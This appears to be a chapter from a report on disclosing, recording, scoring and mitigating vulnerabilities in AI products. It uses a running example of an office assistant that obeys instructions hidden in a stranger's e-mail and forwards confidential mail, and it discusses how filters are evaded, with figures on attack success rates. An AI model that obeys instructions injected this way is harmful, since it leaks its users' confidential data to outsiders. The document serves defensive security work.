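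The scale from disclose.io, an open-source project that publishes free templates for disclosure policies, is mainly about legal protection. Casey Ellis, who co-founded the project in 2016, also founded Bugcrowd, another seller of bug bounty services, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The levels in *Framework — Maturity (diostatus)* are:

| Level | What the organisation has published | What this means for a researcher |
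|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No way to report |
| 1 | A contact | Can reach someone |
| 2 | A policy and a channel for reports | Knows the process but has no legal protection |
| 3 | A promise not to take legal action | Can report safely, but may not be safe while testing |
| 4 | Permission to test, with exceptions to anti-hacking law, copyright law and its own terms of service | Can test safely |
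| 5 | All of Level 4 and a timeline for disclosure | Can also publish if the organisation misses the deadline |

An outsider can check most of this by reading the policy. *The disclose.io Maturity Model* describes a public directory of ratings for thousands of programmes, to which anyone can propose corrections. The project estimates that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 takes a weekend and that reaching Level 3 requires talking to lawyers.

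The weakness is that a company could adopt Level 5 terms from a template and then ignore the reports it receives, because the grade doesn't depend on whether anyone answers them. The company would still face some pressure to respond, since the researcher can publish without its consent after the deadline, typically 90 days, as *Level 5 — Full Safe Harbor + CVD* explains.

HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework*, from 2026, focuses much more on daily practice. HackerOne drew its more than 60 practices from a year of feedback from two advisory boards, one of researchers and one of customers, and sorted them into three tiers, Baseline, Competitive and Exemplary. Baseline programmes give each new report a human response within three business days, and Competitive programmes do so within two. Competitive programmes also fix critical flaws within 90 days, high-severity ones within 120 and the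 rest within 180, with a documented process for exceptions. Only three practices are Exemplary, including accepting reports about everything an organisation owns on the internet.

HackerOne describes the framework as guidance and expects a programme to be at different tiers for different practices. Some practices involve features of HackerOne's platform, so a company that runs its bounty on another platform would have to find equivalents.

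### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of companies that build products with substantial AI. They identified 264 distinct companies from nine product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy in a collection of security.txt files (a standard way for websites to publish a security contact), on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's website.

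Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports. The share was 68% among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. About 40% of all 264 vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy without payment, and 21 vendors offered only a contact address or similar channel. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers were the most likely to mention them, at 48%.

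The researchers divided the 168 policy documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. They then extracted 422 passages from the 48 policies that mentioned AI. Two researchers independently coded 100 randomly chosen passages and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then coded the rest.

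They sorted the vendors into three groups:

- 46 were proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 simply added AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI reports to a separate channel without rewards.
- 115 were silent. They accepted vulnerability reports but didn't mention AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's form had a category for AI flaws, but a researcher couldn't tell whether the vendor wanted such reports.
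- 103 were restrictive. Seven of them refused AI reports, and the other 96 had no channel for reports of any kind.

The name "restrictive" is slightly misleading, since most companies in that group have no policy. The groups also don't quite match the count of 48, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53.

The study's acceptance rates need even more care, because they cover only policies that mention a given flaw:

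| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives a 17% acceptance rate for hallucination reports, but one acceptance out of seven mentions is 14%, the figure the paper uses later. More importantly, the 71% rate for prompt injection means that 10 of the 14 vendors that mention it accept reports of it, which is only about 4% of all 264 vendors. The true share is probably higher, since vendors that don't mention prompt injection may accept such reports under their general rules. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code,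 although its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

Piao and colleagues found that vendors were most willing to accept flaws described by their consequences, such as unauthorised access or damage to a system's integrity, with an acceptance rate of 91%. The researcher who found the office assistant's flaw might therefore do better to describe it as "an outsider can read confidential mail" than as "a prompt injection".

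Only 33 bug bounty programmes published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for these as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a traditional vulnerability.

Piao and colleagues also used archived pages to find 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and 2025. In the first, in December 2018, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Changes were rare until 2023, when seven companies made them, followed by at least twenty companies in 2024 and more than fifteen by August 2025. More than half of the changes concerned which products and flaws were in scope. Policies often lagged behind research. For example, academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did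 in 2023.

The study is a good guide to what vendors publish, but it can't show how they handle the reports they receive. Gartner's lists also favour established products, so the results may not apply to small companies that build on somebody else's model.

### Changes since the study

Google launched a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. It admitted that the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Press reports disagree on whether the bounty covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists them as out of scope, while TechRadar includes them among the vulnerabilities covered. Most likely, Google won't pay for an injection by itself but will pay for what it leads to. The top category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on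 security.

OpenAI previously told researchers that model security issues were poorly suited to bounties because nobody could fix them directly. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections in which a third party's text makes a user's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time.

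If the office assistant were an OpenAI product, this programme would cover the hidden-message attack only if the attack worked reliably enough. Suppose the assistant follows the hidden instruction one time in ten. The report would fall short of the threshold, but a stranger could send the message to ten employees. If all ten ask for a summary and the attempts are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one thread leaks. A threshold for each attempt makes reports easier to check, but it understates the risk from an attacker who can easily try many times.

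OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but the company also runs a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards on biological risks. A vendor can thus exclude a type of flaw in general and still pay well for the cases it considers most dangerous.

### A high level with the flaw out of scope

The assistant's supplier might have an excellent disclosure programme whose policy excludes prompt injection. The researcher would get a courteous reply from a person the next day, but the supplier would then close the report as "Informative", HackerOne's label for valid information that requires no action, for example because the issue is out of scope. Nobody would analyse the flaw or warn customers, and the assistant could still forward confidential mail.

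The supplier could nevertheless do well on all four scales:

| Scale | Why the exclusion need not lower the grade |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model | Advanced engineering requires a record of decisions and trade-offs, which can include a decision to reject the report |
| FIRST | The team sets its own criteria for accepting or rejecting a report |
| disclose.io | Level 5 requires legal protection and a timeline, but the supplier chooses the scope |
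| HackerOne | Keeping a list of exclusions is a Baseline practice, and making it precise is a Competitive one |

On HackerOne's scale, a supplier that excludes "prompt injection through incoming e-mail" would get more credit than one that excludes "AI issues". This is reasonable for researchers, because a precise list saves them wasted work. But a customer who sees only the tier could wrongly conclude that the supplier deals with such flaws.

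Some higher-level practices work against the exclusion. HackerOne's Competitive tier includes paying according to a vulnerability's effect on the business, and a leak of confidential mail should qualify. At the Expert level of the Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model, an engineering team tries to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability. But if the supplier leaves rejected reports out of its database, prompt injection may never appear in the trends the team studies.

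Excluding some types of report can also improve a supplier's statistics. Suppose a supplier receives 80 reports of ordinary bugs, which take 30 days each to fix, and 20 reports of prompt injection, which take 200 days each to mitigate. The average is 64 days. If the supplier excludes prompt injection, the average falls to 30 days, although its products are less safe than before.

An assessor should therefore read the list of exclusions alongside the grade and look at a sample of rejected reports. A company buying the assistant may not be able to see those reports, but before signing a contract it can read the public policy and ask what happens to a report about hidden instructions.

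### The case for excluding AI flaws

In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, eight vendors justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven by saying the behaviour was normal for a model. Five said the results weren't reproducible, four said the risk was low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw.

Google argues that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be infeasible. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible. This reasoning is persuasive when a jailbreak produces an answer that the user could easily find with a web search, but less so when it gives dangerous help that is hard to find elsewhere, because other people may then be harmed.

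Paying for each report is also awkward when thousands of differently worded inputs exploit the same weakness. If the vendor can't remove it, the vendor could keep paying for new wordings indefinitely. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other flaws excluded from its bounties. One aim was to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. A grant pays for the research whether or not it produces a countable bug, so it may suit this kind of flaw better than a bounty.

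These are mostly reasons not to pay a fixed price for every report. They are weaker reasons for refusing to receive reports, and most don't apply to the office assistant. The attack harms someone other than the attacker, and the leak has an obvious impact. The supplier may be unable to fix the model, but it can require approval before the assistant sends mail. Reproducibility is a fair concern, but the researcher could address it by reporting how often the attack worked in, say, fifty attempts.

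Piao and colleagues want vendors to track harmful content through a separate channel, but don't insist that vendors include it in their bounties. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of the publicly reported incidents in their comparison, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so the 41% probably overstates how common these problems are compared with security breaches that nobody publicises.

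### Wider reporting and legal protection

Others want to replace the narrow category of vulnerabilities with a wider one. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, whether or not it affects security. Their 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, has four main parts:

- The vendor documents what the model is for and what it should not do.
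- The documented scope can expand to include common uses that the vendor didn't foresee.
- An automated process helps to reproduce and verify reports.
- An independent panel settles disputes.

The supplier of the office assistant might document that the assistant summarises mail and treats messages only as content. The researcher's report would then describe a clear departure from the documented behaviour. If the supplier rejected the report as normal behaviour for a language model, the researcher could take the dispute to the panel. None of the four maturity scales requires such an arrangement, which would address the problem of suppliers judging their own exclusions. However, the panel would need money, expertise and suppliers willing to accept its decisions.

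Longpre and colleagues focus more on getting reports to everyone who needs them. They built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. A researcher can fill it in once and send a standardised report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar idea in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for instance, would receive reports tagged with the name of one of its models. With such a system, a report about the office assistant could reach the supplier and the developer at the same time.

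Wider reporting gives every recipient more material to sort through. During the design of FLARE-AI, reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted plenty of detail. The form is meant to satisfy both by asking a few questions first and then showing only the relevant fields. Developers can still reject a report or leave the flaw unfixed.

Researchers also need a safe harbour, which is a promise by the organisation not to take legal action against people who test and report in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the others. Overall, about one in five of the 264 vendors offered one. Piao and colleagues cite earlier work by Longpre and others that called for safe harbours, standard reports and a way to pass reports up the supply chain. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that safe harbours could bring a larger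 and more varied group of people into AI safety research.

At disclose.io's Level 4, researchers are legally protected only when they test within the programme's scope, and HackerOne's standard safe harbour likewise covers research that follows the programme's rules. A supplier that excludes its AI assistant from scope may therefore withdraw both the reward and the permission to test. It could keep the permission by stating that it authorises careful testing for prompt injection but won't pay for reports of it.

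A promise from one organisation may not be enough to protect a researcher. Some evidence, such as child sexual abuse images produced by a model, can be illegal to possess or send whatever the researcher's purpose, and only one of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' comparison had guidance on this. Even in ordinary cases, a test may need permission from several companies. The company that uses the office assistant can invite researchers to test it with staff mailboxes created for the purpose, but it can't waive the supplier's or developer's legal rights. Before inviting anyone, it would need to check that those companies' terms allow the test, or get their permission.

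## Recording and ranking vulnerabilities

Organisations have to record flaws found by red teams or outside researchers in enough detail that a colleague can reproduce them months later and decide how urgent they are. For ordinary software, the product's name, its version and a good description are usually enough, but a flaw in an AI system often depends on more than that.

### What a conventional record leaves out

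Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, a published CVE record must name at least one product that has or may have the flaw, and give the flaw's type or cause, a prose description and a public reference. A record that follows these rules can still be hard to find by searching for an AI model. In *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces a record that Amazon published on 25 November 2026 about a flaw in Kiro Web, an AI coding tool. The flaw let a stranger run commands in a subscriber's hosted environment, but only when the tool's agent used certain models. Amazon names five of these, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, in the description. The structured fields contain only the product and the dates between which it was vulnerable, so a customer who searches those fields for GLM-5 won't find the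 record.

A useful record of an AI vulnerability needs at least five more facts:

- **Model version.** A supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's own version number. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the standard catalogue entry on prompt injection, includes advice to test again whenever a new model or new weights come into use.
- **System instructions.** These are the standing text that the model receives before anything from a user. Changing one sentence can make an attack start or stop working.
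- **Tools and permissions.** They determine what an attacker gains.
- **Success rate, with the number of trials.** One success in ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Ten successes in a hundred narrow this to between 6% and 17%.
- **Results on other models.** If the same attack works on several models, switching to another one probably won't help. A few failures prove little, because an attack that never works in 20 trials could still have a true rate of 14%.

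An attack's success rate applies only to the wording the testers used. Someone with more patience may find wording that works more often, so the record should include the exact text and how long the testers spent on it.

### The fifteen elements of 2024

Fazelnia and colleagues proposed fifteen minimum elements for an AI vulnerability record. Five are administrative (an "AI-CVE ID", vendor, reporter, date and current status). Two identify the model and the products that use it. Five cover the flaw (weakness type, root cause, description, exploitability and references), and the last three are impact, severity and mitigation.

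Requiring mitigation makes sense when a flaw may never be patchable. But none of the fifteen elements is specifically for system instructions, an agent's permissions or a success rate. "Exploitability" covers the skill, access and steps an attacker needs, but not how often those steps work. The paper's sample record also shows how easily a completed form can be unhelpful. It covers services from both Google and Amazon, gives the version as "2017", and lists the status as "Resolved with defensive techniques". A customer couldn't tell from this whether a particular model was still vulnerable.

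The established programmes have mostly added AI flaws to their existing systems instead of adopting the separate database that the paper proposed. Palo Alto Networks notes that the US government's AI Action Plan also encourages people to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. But Keller complains in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security vendor Zafran, that AI vulnerabilities have no internationally adopted equivalent of the CVE ID.

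### Four shared systems

Four public systems give people common names for AI flaws, but they name different things:

| System | What it names | For the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A particular flaw in a product | An ID, if an authorised organisation assigns one |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | The kind of mistake behind a flaw | CWE-1427, or a neighbouring entry |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures of AI systems in security, ethics or performance | A report of the hidden-message attack |
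| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' methods | Indirect prompt injection |

AVID is a community project, unrelated to the database that Fazelnia and colleagues proposed. AVID's scope is wider than CVE's, so a biased model can have an entry. ATLAS sorts attack methods into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Last Week in AI (2026) reported 84 techniques across 16 tactics in February, including new techniques for attacking agents, such as publishing a poisoned tool. A reference to ATLAS helps a red team plan similar tests but doesn't establish that any product is vulnerable.

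CWE, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, has changed the most. The CWE Program first added prompt injection as an example under command injection, a much older type of flaw, then in 2024 gave it its own entry, CWE-1427, as a subtype. In September 2025, the CWE Program (2025) released version 4.18, which added CWE-1434 for insecure settings of a generative model, defined as settings that produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". Applying this definition requires measuring that rate. In April 2026, the CWE Program (2026) released version 4.20, which added a category for weaknesses specific to AI. The current version is 5.0, from 28 October, according to the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026).

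CWE-1427 may not be the right label for the office assistant, even though the attack is a prompt injection. The entry covers products that build prompts in a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. According to its guidance, the root cause may be a different weakness if the problem is a third-party source that the product should never have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Hidden text in a stranger's e-mail is such a source. A CVE record can list several causes, so the company could record CWE-1427 provisionally and add CWE-250, the entry for unnecessary privileges.

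Labels can also be wrong. CIRCL lists 32 CVE records under CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection. One of the latest describes a flaw in how IBM's operating system for business servers calls a software library, which has no apparent connection with language models. Reading the records before counting prompt injections by label would help catch such errors.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE ID

The CVE Program has no separate test for AI. Since August 2024, its members, mostly suppliers who assign IDs for their own products, have not been allowed to decide whether to assign an ID based on the technology alone. A flaw in an AI product qualifies if it has a security impact, somebody has disclosed it or is expected to, and the product is or was publicly available, even if no fix exists. If members can't decide after a reasonable effort, they should assign an ID so that people can at least discuss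 the problem.

Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. Each product gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use those functions, and otherwise they all share one. For prompt injection, the number of IDs therefore depends on whether anyone can build a safe product around a model that can't reliably separate instructions from data. In practice, members seem to assume that this is possible, since GitLab's and Amazon's flaws have separate IDs. This is compatible with NVIDIA's view that the fault lies in the application, although the rules don't exclude models as such.

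In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed draft guidance meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should get CVE IDs. Board members wanted the draft to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

If the office assistant is a commercial product, its supplier would normally have the first chance to assign an ID. If the supplier hasn't done so within 72 hours of the flaw becoming public, a body higher in the programme must decide whether the flaw qualifies. An assistant that the company built for its own staff would get no ID, however serious the flaw, because the product was never publicly available.

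### A record for the office assistant

With invented test results, the company's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming e-mail and can send confidential threads to outside addresses |
| Owner, date and status | Head of messaging; found 9 March; open |
| Product and model | Assistant release 4.2; model version as confirmed by the supplier on 10 March |
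| System instructions | Company's version 7, with a stored copy; the supplier's own instructions unknown |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the user's whole mailbox; sends mail to any address without approval |
| Conditions | An outsider sends one e-mail, and the employee asks for a summary |
| Success rate | 10 of 100 trials with one wording, after two days of testing |
| Other models | 2 of 100 on the supplier's next model, according to the supplier |
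| Types | CWE-1427 (provisional) and CWE-250; indirect prompt injection in ATLAS |
| Public identifier | None yet |
| Retest | After any change to the model, instructions or permissions |

Entering "unknown" here keeps readers from assuming that the company checked the supplier's instructions, and shows the owner what to ask for.

Some of this could go into a CVE record too. The CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires AI companies that assign IDs to provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. The CVE Program also recommends that they record configurations, exposure and dependencies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary authority to assign IDs. The pilot mainly responds to AI that discovers flaws, but the same details would help with flaws in AI products.

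### Severity, likelihood and autonomy

A CVE record identifies a flaw but does not establish how soon to fix it. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made this point at the CVE Program's July forum. To rank a flaw, an organisation also needs to know whether attackers are exploiting it and whether they can reach it in the organisation's own systems.

The usual starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains and which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. The current version is 4.0, from 2023, but many records also have a score from version 3.1, which is easier to calculate by hand. When a flaw's effects stay within the vulnerable component, the 3.1 base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and limited to 10:

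- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four are the attack vector (0.85 if the attack works over a network), attack complexity (0.77 if low, 0.44 if high), privileges required (0.85 if none, 0.62 if low, 0.27 if high) and user interaction (0.85 if none, 0.62 if the victim must do something).

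For the Kiro Web flaw, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, so the impact is 5.87. An attacker needs no privileges, but the user must take some action, so the exploitability is 2.84. The total rounds up to 8.8, which matches Amazon's record.

Version 4.0 has more questions, and the score comes from a table based on expert rankings of different combinations of answers. The Kiro Web flaw scores 7.5 in this version instead of 8.8. One reason is a new question about whether the attack needs particular conditions. Amazon answered yes, presumably because of the models. But a prompt injection that reveals the hidden instructions of OpsTree's REMS product scores higher in the new version, rising from 4.3 in version 3.1 to 5.3 in 4.0. A company that mixes scores from the two versions in one list may put its flaws in the wrong order.

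These examples also show that calling a flaw "prompt injection" does not indicate how severe it is. Their version 3.1 scores range from 4.3 for OpsTree's flaw to 8.8 for Amazon's, and GitLab's leak of private issues scored 6.4.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE anywhere in the world within the next 30 days. FIRST updates the estimates daily and released the fourth version of the model in March 2025. EPSS doesn't estimate whether attackers will target a particular company, and it covers only flaws with CVE IDs. For the office assistant's flaw, a missing EPSS score would mean nobody had made an estimate. Treating missing scores as zero would push many AI flaws to the bottom of the list.

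OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System adjusts CVSS scores for the properties of AI agents. In version 0.5, a draft from 2025, the assessor starts with a CVSS score and rates ten properties, such as autonomy, control over tools and unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The final score is the average of the CVSS score and the total for the ten properties, reduced slightly if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. This average can be lower than the CVSS score, even though autonomy doesn't make a flaw less dangerous. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 in an agent with six points would get about 6.6 before any reduction. Scores from the two systems therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

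### Two flaws in the same product

Suppose the office assistant reaches the company's mail server through a connector, a small program that the company runs itself. The connector has a conventional flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on its administration page run commands on the machine. Under CVSS 3.1, the two flaws compare as follows:

| | Connector flaw | Hidden-message flaw |
|---|---|---|
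| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.22, 0 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 4.22 |
| Privileges required, user interaction | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.62 |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| **Base score** | **8.8** | **7.1** |

The connector flaw ranks first on severity alone because an attacker could use it to take over the whole machine, whereas the assistant leaks mail and sends a message that no employee wrote.

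CVSS also lets an organisation adjust the base score to its own circumstances. This company's administration page is reachable only from a separate management network, which lowers the attack vector value from 0.85 to 0.62. Only two administrators have accounts, so the value for privileges drops to 0.27. Together, these changes lower the connector flaw's exploitability to 0.90. Neither adjustment applies to the hidden-message flaw, because anyone can e-mail the staff.

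CVSS has no metric for an agent's permissions, but the company can account for them indirectly by rating the importance of the information the agent can expose. The assistant can read whole mailboxes, including contracts, and send their contents anywhere, so the company rates confidentiality as highly important, which multiplies the confidentiality value by 1.5. The company gives the connector the same rating because it handles the same mail, but the connector's impact is already at its maximum, so the rating does not raise it.

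| Ranking | Connector flaw | Hidden-message flaw | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 8.8 | 7.1 | Connector |
| With exposure and permissions | 6.8 | 8.5 | Hidden message |
| The same, if the assistant can only write drafts | 6.8 | 4.3 | Connector |

In the last row, the hidden-message flaw's score drops by half even though the model hasn't changed. The company therefore needs to update the ranking whenever somebody changes the permissions, so the record has to list them.

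OWASP's draft system might not have changed the order. Both flaws are in the same product, and an assessor who gave each flaw the agent's six points would raise or lower both scores together. The order changes only if the assessor counts, for each flaw, just the properties it lets an attacker use.

### From tickets to root causes

The SANS grid and OWASP's defect management practice grade recording and ranking for software in general. Applied to AI flaws, the steps look roughly like this:

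| Practice, from low to high | What it adds | What happens to the hidden-message flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tickets | The flaw is in writing somewhere | Three teams report it in different words, and one closes its ticket as "odd AI behaviour" |
| A register with owners | One entry, one responsible person and a date for review | It stays below the connector flaw because of its lower severity |
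| Ranking by exploitability | Exposure, permissions and known attacks | It moves to the top |
| Analysis of root causes | A search for the same cause elsewhere | The company finds other agents that read strangers' text and can send data out |

To merge tickets, the company needs a rule for what counts as one flaw. The CVE Program counts flaws separately if they can be fixed independently, and counts conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination as one. Under this rule, fifty wordings of the hidden passage would be one entry. The model's tendency to follow the passage and the assistant's permission to send mail would also share an entry, because the leak needs both. The company should still list them as two causes in its root-cause analysis, because the first calls for checking every product that runs on the same model, and the second for checking every agent with similar permissions.

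A more elaborate ranking isn't always worth the time. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of Capital One, a US bank, observed that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. If an administrator needs only an afternoon to stop the assistant from sending mail, the company should do that before debating the flaw's exact score. Ranking is more useful for flaws that need the supplier's help, a new approval process or a budget.

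An alternative is to replace the score with answers to a few questions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA does this in its Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The questions include whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether the attack gives the attacker partial or total control. For the Kiro Web flaw, CISA answered "none", "no" and "total". These answers are easier to dispute than a score of 8.8, because anyone who disagrees can point to the one they would change.

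### Scores with little data behind them

One objection to AI severity scores is that nobody has enough data to calibrate them. To know how much an agent's autonomy should add to a score, researchers would need records of many attacks on agents with different degrees of autonomy, and of the damage those attacks did. Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable score for AI flaws needs further research, and that the same flaw may be trivial in one application and catastrophic in another.

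The available exploitation figures don't help much. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, an analysis by the security vendor Expel, puts "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2%, based on the AI-related CVEs it tracks. A flaw in an AI product may be entirely conventional, so this figure can't be used as the exploitation rate for prompt injection. Successful prompt injections may also leave little trace, since a leaked e-mail thread looks like an e-mail an employee sent.

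Second opinions on severity are also becoming rarer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST has stopped routinely publishing its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE ID has provided one. That organisation is often the supplier, which may prefer a low score.

The scores can be useful even though they don't measure expected damage. CVSS has never measured it either, and its weights and rankings rest largely on expert judgement, but security teams still find it useful for deciding what to look at first. Rough scores can still put vulnerabilities in the right order, and a company can check whether changing a doubtful answer would change that order.

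For the office assistant, the least certain answer is attack complexity. The hidden message works only one time in ten, which might justify "high", but the attacker can simply send more messages, which suggests "low". Changing the answer to "high" lowers the base score from 7.1 to 5.9 and the adjusted score from 8.5 to 7.3. The hidden-message flaw still ranks above the connector flaw, which scores 6.8, so the company doesn't need to decide which answer is right. However, if every employee on the management network had an ordinary account on the connector, that flaw would score 8.0, and the ranking would depend on the answer for attack complexity.

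This defence supports using the scores to decide what to fix first, but not adding them up to report that risk has fallen by 30%, because the distance between a 6 and an 8 has no known meaning. A company that keeps the individual answers and test results alongside each score can at least recalculate its ranking when better evidence about attacks emerges.

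## Fixing a vulnerability when the model cannot simply be patched

It is usually clear when a coding error has been fixed. Suppose the flaw in the office assistant's mail connector is a missing permission check. A developer adds the check, a tester repeats the attack, and the connector blocks it. It will block the same attack every time, because the code now includes the check. The developer may have missed another route to the same function, but a colleague can read the code and look for one.

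The hidden-message flaw has no line of code to correct. If the supplier switches to its next model and the attack works 2 times in 100 instead of 10, the company has only mitigated the flaw, because the cause remains. Remediation would require a model that reliably separates instructions from data.

A company can remediate some flaws in models, for example by replacing a poisoned model with a clean copy. It can also remediate one part of a flaw and only mitigate another. If the assistant loses its permission to send mail and has no other way to pass data to an outsider, the company can call the leak fixed, but it should still list the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions as an open flaw.

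### What each response leaves behind

| Response | For the office assistant | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change the surrounding code | Block mail to any new address until the employee approves it | The model still obeys hidden text, and employees may approve without reading |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Scan incoming mail for instructions and outgoing mail for confidential text | Attacks the filter misses, and legitimate mail it blocks |
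| Retrain or replace the model | The supplier trains the model to ignore instructions in mail | A lower success rate, and possibly new weaknesses |
| Reduce permissions | Let the assistant write drafts but not send them | Distorted summaries, and bad drafts that an employee might send |
| Withdraw the feature | Switch off the assistant's access to mail | Staff who miss the feature and may connect a tool of their own |
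| Accept the risk | A named manager signs for it until a set date | The whole flaw |

The company has most control over the code surrounding the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check the model's output before releasing it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacks targeted secrets that the testers had planted, which a program can detect more easily than a confidential thread that could be about anything. For the office assistant, checking the address a message is going to would be easier than checking its content.

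Filters that look for attacks in the input are weaker. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. Many products use a second, smaller model as the filter, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the main model can decode and the small model can't. A filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares input filters to the firewalls that companies put in front of insecure websites, which catch known attacks but don't make the website secure. Filters can also make a product less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one filter stopped every attack in a fixed set on every model tested, but the defences that did well on this set often made the agents worse at their ordinary work.

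Retraining is normally up to the developer, who may put it off. Anthropic largely dealt with some behavioural weaknesses in its Mythos 5 model by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions) on claude.ai, its own chat service, and left the training fix for later models. This is a sensible way to help users quickly, but a company that builds its own product on the model supplies its own system prompt, so it doesn't get the mitigation automatically.

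David C recommends that companies set a model's permissions as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. If a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has limited those tools, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. Withdrawing a feature should therefore be one of the normal responses to a vulnerability, although few companies will want to do it once their staff depend on the feature.

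Accepting a risk can also be reasonable. In *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching* (Zorz, 2026), security chief Brian Blakley recalls that a payment company would often delay a patch on purpose, because an interruption might cost more than the risk of an attack. If a ticket stays open for a year because nobody knows what to do with it, nobody has decided to accept the risk, even if the outcome is the same.

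### How many clean tests are enough

After applying a mitigation, the company has to measure how often the attack still works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

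| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

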